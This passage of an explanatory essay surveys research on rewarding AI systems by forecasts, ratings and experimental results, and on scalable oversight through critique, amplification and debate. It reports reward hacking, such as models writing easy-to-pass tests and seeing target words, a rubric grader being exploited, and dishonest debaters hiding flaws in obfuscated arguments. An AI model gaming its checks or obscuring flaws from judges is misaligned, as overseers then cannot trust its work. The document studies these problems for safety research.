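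q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast, so the model does best when p equals q. It gains nothing from exaggerating its confidence or giving the answer a rater would like to hear.

The exercise is worthless if the model has access to the outcomes. Its training data may include later text than the developer thinks. If it searches the web, an article with an old date may include a later update. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious leak, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose somebody asked in 2024 whether a city would open a new rail line before 2035, and the question appears in a 2026 collection of settled questions. The answer is almost certainly yes, because a no normally couldn't be confirmed until 2035. A model trained on such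 collections could learn to answer yes to every question with a distant deadline.

Training on settled questions has nevertheless produced good forecasters for their size. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that roughly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often events happened. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated their questions automatically from news articles. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes made better forecasts than a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family without that training.

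The questions in this work mostly concern events weeks or months ahead, and skill at forecasting these may not carry over to events decades away. Suppose a city's transport policy has a 1% chance of changing in any month. A model that always predicts no change is right 99% of the time about the next month, with an average penalty of 0.01. Over ten years, the chance of no change falls to 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, so predicting no change is wrong about 70% of the time. Training on short-range questions does little to teach the model what eventually causes such changes. The specialists in Tetlock and colleagues' study also lost accuracy much faster on some topics than on others as the horizon grew, and their short-range success would not have shown which topics those were.

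Developers could create long-range forecasting questions with known answers by training a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and asking it about 2015. The model would have far less training data than a modern one, and the developers would have to exclude every later edition and commentary from that data. History also provides only one outcome for each question, and many outcomes share a cause, so a thousand questions about different cities in 2009 would largely test whether the model had predicted one financial crisis.

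Choosing a plan also requires forecasting what would happen if the city built proposal D instead of C, whereas settled questions are about what did happen. The city can check only the forecast for the proposal it builds. If developers use the forecaster's predictions as a reward, the forecaster becomes another reward model. It learned from results instead of ratings, so it doesn't necessarily have the raters' biases, but a system that searches for plans with impressive forecasts will still find ones the forecaster overestimates.

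### Rewarding each step by a forecast

A person can supply the forecast too, and can do so for each step of a long task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows from it:

credit for a step = reward now + later rewards

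MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will turn out to be:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's forecast

MONA is meant to make training safer. Ordinary training can teach a system a series of steps that each look harmless but together earn a reward nobody intended. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Because the reward depended on passing the tests, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests earned credit only if the overseer judged them to be good, so making them easy brought no extra reward.

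MONA also removes the delay, since a forecast is available as soon as the system takes a step. A transit planner trained this way would get separate scores for its route, stations and timetable. These scores would make it much easier to tell which choices deserve credit than a single ridership figure ten years later would.

The drawback is that human judgment again sets the ceiling, because the overseer's forecast is a rating made in advance. If the overseer doesn't see why an unfamiliar layout would attract passengers, the system gets little reward for drawing it, and the reward for that step doesn't increase if the layout later succeeds. The ceiling may be higher than for whole plans, since people can often judge one step better than a hundred at once, and the overseer could consult simulators or a trained forecaster first. Overseers can also revise their opinions between training runs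 as new results come in, but only about the kinds of layout that cities have built.

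## Research proposals: ratings compared with results

Research proposals are easier to check than transit plans, where almost nobody finds out in time whether an overseer's forecasts are right. People can carry out a small computing project in a few weeks, so researchers have compared experts' ratings of proposals with the results of carrying them out.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 specialists in language processing to write one research idea each. An AI system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. All the ideas concerned prompting, the study of how best to instruct a language model. A model rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 specialists then rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. They rated the AI ideas as more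 novel than the human ones, 5.64 against 4.84 on average, and about as likely to work. The human writers may not have submitted their best work. Most thought of an idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submissions in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

In the follow-up study *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers chose a topic and received a random idea on it. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. 58 specialists wrote 181 reviews of the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

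| Average score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

After the projects were carried out, ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas then rated higher on all four, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

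Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Those who saw the finished papers could check the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea, for example, earned praise for its plan to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer criticized the lack of human judges. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six of the AI ideas, but leaving those six out of the analysis did not change the conclusions.

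For training, whether higher-rated ideas turn out better matters more than whether ratings are too high on average. Si and colleagues found little sign that higher-rated ideas did turn out better. The correlation between overall scores given before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For effectiveness scores, it was 0.02 and 0.17. These estimates are very imprecise. With 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings could still have been moderately useful.

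Disagreement among reviewers would keep the correlations low even if some reviewers judged well. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The agreement rate was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores given after the work was done are also opinions, though the reviewers had seen the results by then.

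All the ideas came from one inexpensive kind of research, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now two years old. A newer model might propose methods that work more often. But ratings made in advance also hardly predicted which human ideas would succeed, so the raters' poor predictions were not limited to the AI ideas.

### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Ratings of excitement and novelty are partly a matter of taste. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question with a factual answer in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper.

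Twenty-five specialists judged 45 pairs of ideas from their own fields, with five specialists on each pair. Their majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Even the best specialist on each topic, whom the researchers picked out afterwards, was right only 60% of the time. Each specialist agreed with the majority of the five, themselves included, 75% of the time, only a little more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

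Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. The trained system was right on 64.4% of the specialists' pairs and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Past results evidently contained useful patterns that the specialists, who spent about nine minutes on each pair, did not apply.

The small sample weakens the comparison with the specialists, because 64.4% of 45 pairs is only seven more correct answers than they gave. Published papers may also contain clues to which idea worked better, since researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one, though Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy depended little on which idea was newer. They also tested it on 33 pairs from the unpublished projects that Si and colleagues had commissioned, and it was right on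 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on public leaderboard results predicted winners at least as well as frontier models. The experiments covered only language processing and do not show whether such a model would help a system that generates its own ideas.

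### Peer review and later influence

Conference reviewers judge finished papers, so they can see the results but not how much other researchers will use them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two tests of such reviewing at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of the same 100 papers and 12 or 13 are on both lists, each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts, and they disagree about 25 or so papers in total.

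About half of the variation in scores came from the reviewers rather than the papers. If that half is unrelated to a paper's later influence, the correlation between score and influence can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, and it could be much lower.

Cortes and Lawrence, who analyzed the 2014 test, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Reviewers may therefore be better at ruling out weak papers than at finding the best ones, as the quick score for chip layouts seems to be with layouts. However, citations are only a proxy for influence, and acceptance by a leading conference may attract citations regardless of a paper's scores.

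### What to reward in a proposal

Developers who want to train a system to propose research can reward it in several ways, and each involves a different wait.

| Reward | What earns it | Wait for a new result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric drawn from papers | Features that a published study had | None beyond the grading itself |
| Citations | Attention from other researchers | Years |
| Execution | Better measured performance | Minutes for a small model, years for many medical trials |

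Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took the first approach. A language model read thousands of papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan against the requirements. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the penalty because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

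Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals, written by the model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and expected it to produce better results in 73%, but found it more feasible in only 36%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73% is a forecast, and specialists making similar forecasts did no better than chance in Wen and colleagues' test. The experts may have been better at judging a plan's thoroughness, which they could assess by reading it.

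The grader could also be exploited. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising while a stronger model's scores began to lag behind, and the plans gained unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

Rubrics like these favor the route the original researchers took. The experts considered 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan, but a plan that reached the goal in an unexpected way could still lose points on the other 16%. But developers can use rubrics in fields where they can't run quick experiments. According to three larger language models, a model trained on medical papers wrote better plans for medical goals. It also improved on machine learning goals, so much of what it learned was probably general good practice in planning.

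Citations reflect a whole research community's judgment of a paper after its publication. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a model, Scientific Judge, learns from pairs of published papers to predict which one received relatively more citations. Its predictions then serve as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The published papers already have citations, so training doesn't have to wait for new ones.

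This reward may favor fashionable topics, and a method can attract citations because it is easy to use or because other researchers are refuting it. Scientific Judge also learns from titles and abstracts. Abstracts usually report a study's findings, which a proposal doesn't have yet, so a model trained against such a judge could learn to write as if success were certain.

*TIGER* (2026) addresses that weakness in a system that learns the taste of a single researcher. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, and the system loses points if it presents expected outcomes as established results. This makes it harder to earn a reward through style, but a high score still means only that the researcher would probably like the idea.

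### An automated laboratory for machine learning

Running the experiment avoids these problems by testing the idea itself. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes an idea in plain English, a model writes the code for it, and a cluster of computers runs the experiment and returns a score. The two tasks were to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics and to train a small language model faster.

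The researchers first used the laboratory for an evolutionary search. In each round, the model saw earlier ideas with their scores, then proposed variations on the successful ones as well as new ideas. Over ten rounds, each model tried 500 ideas for the mathematics task and 800 for the speed task. The best mathematics method reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the speed task, the best method cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts had already reached 2.1 minutes.

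Si and colleagues then used the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. In the mathematics task, the average accuracy of the model's ideas rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. In the speed task, the model came to rely on two simple ideas, which made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

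The reward explains much of this. An idea scored zero if its code failed to run, and complicated ideas failed more often. This kind of training improved the average score, although science benefits from the best result. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while an ambitious one scores 70 but works only one time in five. The ambitious idea averages 14, so training discourages it, yet a researcher who tries ten such ideas has an 89% chance of finding at least one that scores 70.

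The training for the speed task used about 8,700 experiments of 25 minutes each. Run one after another, they would have taken about five months. The laboratory could run all 128 experiments in a round at once, which reduces the running time to little more than a day.

The score was still a proxy. During early development, some proposals changed the small model so it could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this. They also did not check whether the winning ideas would help a larger model.

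Laboratories of this kind are most common where the whole experiment is software. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, also describes systems that operate laboratory robots and others that give part of the work to people. A robot can work overnight and prepare many samples at once, so it saves the most time when handling samples takes up most of the experiment. It saves much less when most of the time is spent waiting for a reaction to finish or a cell culture to grow.

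### Agents that carry out a whole project

In Si and colleagues' laboratory, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents that had to make more of those choices themselves. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

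The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable, and the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals, and when these failed, it concluded that no such signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

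The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward. This experiment can't show that they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

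Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but most also wrongly expected them to get stuck in technical errors.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the researchers who ran the study were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The research team published the reviews and many of the records so that others could check their conclusions. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, and the team plans further tests with newer models.

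### Research that machine labor cannot hurry

Unlimited machine labor lets a laboratory run any number of experiments side by side, but it can't start an experiment that depends on a result before the result is in. The shortest possible time is therefore:

number of successive rounds × duration of one experiment

Ten rounds of 25-minute experiments take a little over four hours. Ten rounds of five-year medical trials take 50 years, and ten rounds of ten-year transit projects take a century.

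Si and colleagues found that, for the same number of ideas, a search with access to its earlier results produced better methods than one that generated all its ideas at once. Running every experiment in a single round would save time but give up this advantage.

Research stays slow when the effect takes years to appear, as with late side effects, aging, child development, the recovery of a forest and the consequences of an economic policy. Other studies depend on events that nobody can schedule, such as large earthquakes, or on people who are hard to find, such as patients with a rare disease. Reliable early indicators can shorten the wait in some of these cases.

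Goel and colleagues point out that nobody can build an accurate enough simulator for most of medicine, and that letting a system learn by trial and error on patients would raise ethical concerns, especially early in training, when many of its plans would be bad. Bad treatment plans can injure people, whereas a program that fails 80% of the time wastes some computing power.

An AI laboratory can test thousands of ideas on small models in a day, but learning whether an idea still helps at the largest scale requires training a very large model, which is expensive and can take months.

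## Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

Where results are slow or expensive to collect, developers can try to improve the ratings instead. Scalable oversight methods aim to do this by helping people judge work they could not judge reliably alone. Weak-to-strong generalization, by contrast, leaves a weak supervisor's labels as they are and relies on the student model to improve on them. If scalable oversight works, it raises the limit that raters' judgment places on training.

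### When checking is easier than producing

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, starts from a premise in the theory of computation that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. For example, someone factoring 8,051 into two primes may have to try 23 primes to find one that divides it, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with a single multiplication. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit test number from cryptography, a computer could multiply two proposed factors almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors.

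The premise that checking work is easier than doing it is doubtful for a city plan. A reviewer can easily check some claims, such as the slope of a tunnel. But to confirm that the plan has no serious flaw, the reviewer would have to look for every possible one, which could take as much work as designing the plan. And until the transit line opens, nobody can confirm that 40,000 people a day will ride it.

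Checking for one particular flaw is much easier than checking that a piece of work has none. A reviewer may overlook that a timetable leaves passengers 30 seconds to change trains, but can confirm it in a minute once somebody points it out.

### Critique

In the simplest form of scalable oversight, a model points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. They collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 passages, and trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written. In one example, a model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

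People who saw the model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose, they found the planted flaw 50% more often. The passages were mostly short, so a person could check each critique against the text. The result doesn't show that people judged the summaries more accurately overall.

Larger models wrote more convincing summaries, but they were also better at criticizing their own. Saunders and colleagues then compared how well models detected flawed answers with how well they described the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, so a large model may detect problems that it can't explain to a rater.

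In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

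The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

A critic that finds real bugs can still make a reviewer's ratings worse if it also invents bugs. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug, and a reviewer working alone misses ten of them but never rejects a sound program. A critic finds 16 of the 20 bugs but also invents bugs in 24 of the sound programs. A reviewer who believes every critique makes 28 mistakes instead of ten. One who accepts the real bugs and recognizes three quarters of the invented ones still makes ten mistakes, missing four bugs and rejecting six sound programs. The critic improves the ratings only if the reviewer recognizes more than three quarters of the invented bugs while still accepting the real ones.

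Training a critic on human approval also recreates the original problem in the critic. If raters can't tell a real flaw from a convincing invented one, the critic will learn to invent convincing flaws.

### Decomposition

A person may be unable to judge a whole transit plan but able to answer many smaller questions about it. Christiano and colleagues built iterated amplification around this idea. A person receives a hard question, divides it into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the model in training, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. Training repeats four steps, which run at the same time:

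1. The person answers sample questions with help from copies of the model, and the system records each subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with help from copies of the main model.
4. The main model learns to give those answers in one step.

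At first, the main model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and the model learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones. The person working with several copies of the model stays a little ahead of the model alone, which keeps learning from their joint answers. Ideally, the model's answers come close to those a huge team of copies of the person would have given.

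Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. A short script stood in for the person and broke the questions into smaller ones by fixed rules.

| Task | How the script divided it | Times training consulted the script |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, then ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
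| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point nearer the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all entries that match a pattern | Split the pattern into two narrower ones and add the results | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks nearly as well, using at most modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification also trained on many questions, but the imitator produced the answers, so the script had to supply only thousands of examples of how to divide a question.

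The experiment shows that a model can learn a task from its decomposition without being given the final answers. It doesn't show that people can divide real problems this well, because the script made no mistakes and the tasks had exact rules. The script could also look up the correct answer to any basic question, such as where one shuffle sends an item.

In an example from the paper's appendix, a person compares two transit designs by first asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness leads to further questions about particular groups of passengers, typical delays and likely ridership. Someone then has to weigh the answers against each other, which involves values as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues point out that dividing the work need not be efficient. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better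 than one, the model can still learn from them.

The outline divides the task of estimating likely ridership into measuring current use, correcting the measurements and extrapolating the trend. A model can look up current use, but the extrapolation would still be a forecast even if it were divided further.

### Debate

In debate, two models argue for their answers and a person decides which one wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and a second model, the critic, looks for errors. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation, and the critic disputes one step that relies on a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different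 version. The person then needs to check only which version is installed, not the whole program.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced the method. Its central assumption is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. They use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to show how much a debate could add. The judge is a fast program H, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge answers question q alone, it can solve only problems that have fast solutions. If a model may propose a solution x for the judge to check, the judge can confirm any answer for which:

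there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes

Factoring belongs here, because x can be the factors. A second model that may object to the solution extends this to:

there is an x such that, for every objection y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Debates with more rounds can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a debate played perfectly can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

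They illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, two more than the true number. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about only one number, and the judge only has to check a few sums and test whether that number is prime.

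*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for essentially every problem debate can solve, the number of places where the judge must look at the transcript needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size therefore adds a fixed number of places to look. Both theorems assume ideal debaters, and neither shows that human judges are reliable enough.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels to support it. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the lying program could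 try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% when they were random to 85.2% in the debate.

Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) used judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these two studies found "some positive signs" that debate makes judgments more accurate. Both studies used standard datasets with known answers.

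### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The experiments revealed a serious weakness in debate, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of their claims. The researchers wrote new rules to stop them. For example, a debater could question a copy of the opponent who had not seen the later part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to change their story.

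Barnes and Christiano also had to change how the judge scored probabilities. Suppose a claim is true in 98% of similar cases. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever's number is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. So they scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that debater gave to the actual outcome. The average score is then about −0.10 for the honest debater and −0.18 for the dishonest one, because the dishonest debater's large losses when the claim is false outweigh its small gains when the claim is true.

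Researchers studying debate found no rule that stopped what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if both know that the conclusion is false. For example, a fast test proves that the number RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

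If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because a randomly checked step is almost always correct even in the flawed argument. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably fine and the other says it probably contains an error.

The honest debater can't always avoid the problem by giving a simpler argument. An expert who has seen many similar cases may have good reason to be 90% confident, but may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable version of a computation can be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own version is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions lack arguments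 short or robust enough for debate to verify.

### Debating probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. He only gives probabilities that the subclaims are true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward, which Bob loses, is proportional to:

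direction × (answer − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if she says "too low" and −1 if she says "too high". The answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. A person supplies the answer in the last round, but in earlier rounds it comes from the probabilities Bob gives to the smaller claims that the subclaim depends on, so he loses points if his estimates are inconsistent.

Suppose that Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing from her obfuscation. But if Bob gives 20% to a subclaim that Alice knows is true, she can pick it and gain 0.8.

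An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile. Bob can assign slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims, and these small doubts can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must satisfy:

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ · ε

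An argument is more stable if ρ is smaller. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that an argument concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to make that conclusion false, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob, and that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because every step must be correct, so they suggest having a program check those instead.

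Stability also reduces the training needed. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, ordinary debate would need about 10⁴, or 10,000, debates to catch a single hidden flaw. With a ρ of 4, the new method needs on the order of 4⁴, or 256, to get a useful signal. But the guaranteed limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee is therefore practical only if each claim divides into very few parts, which limits how far ρ can be below the number of parts.

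This work is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that language models trained under these rules behave as the theorems predict. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

All three methods leave a final question for one person, who may lack the right expertise. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead use specialists who each know one part of a problem. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not heart disease.

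For each multiple-choice question, the developer picks one option at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. Most replies only rule an option out, but they are enough to estimate how often a model is right. A correct model never chooses an option that a specialist has ruled out. If there are K options, a wrong model chooses the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). This gives:

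accuracy = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

Here q is the share of questions where the model avoided the ruled-out option. With four options and q at 90%, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Yin and colleagues compared these estimates with the accuracy measured on each full set of correct answers. The small samples had 300 questions, or 120 for science. The combined estimate used the sample of correct answers and a larger number of ruled-out answers.

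| Test | Sample of correct answers | Same number of ruled-out answers | Combined | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 64.2% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 59.5% |

Estimates from ruled-out answers are right on average but less precise. On general knowledge, their standard error was about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for estimates from correct answers. To get the same precision, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many ruled-out answers as correct ones, where K is the number of answer options. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and about 71 times as many for a test in which models assigned financial reports to one of 16 industries with about 20% accuracy.

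The estimates can also serve as a training signal. Yin and colleagues used them to guide two programs that search for good ways to organize AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical texts. They tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, so the results may be overstated.

These experiments involved no specialists. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from known correct ones, so every "no" was accurate, but real specialists make mistakes, and their fields overlap. The method also requires the correct option to be in somebody's field. For a software fault, each engineer can say whether the fault is in their own component. If the question is which of four transit plans will attract the most passengers, no specialist can rule out any of them with certainty.

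### Combining evidence that can fail together

Bowkis and colleagues object that methods for dividing a task into subtasks don't specify how to combine the answers. Dividing a fuzzy task also usually leaves some subtasks that are still hard to judge, though they accept that it can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Their larger concern is that the answers are probabilities, and that the errors in them are often correlated.

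Ten research papers might each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong, their errors are independent, and the safety assessment fails only if all ten are wrong, the chance of failure is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false and invalidates them all, the chance of failure is at least one in 20. A judge could check every paper, correctly give each a 20% chance of error, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

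Transit forecasts have the same weakness. A planner may forecast each station separately, but all the forecasts may assume that people will keep commuting five days a week.

Irving and colleagues raised part of this problem in 2018. They suggested that one debater could summarize all the evidence while the other challenged any part of the summary. This works if the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but the researchers were not sure it works in general.

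Prover-estimator debate offers a partial answer. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over every combination of true and false subclaims, so he can state that ten papers are likely to fail together. The definition of stability also allows for any correlation between errors. In the drug example, if each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%, even if the errors coincide as badly as possible. With 60 studies and independent errors, that chance would be almost zero. The guarantee is therefore weak unless each subclaim is close to certain.

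Bob's probabilities also only need to be accurate enough that Alice cannot detect an error. If neither knows that the ten papers share a false assumption, their debate will not reveal it.

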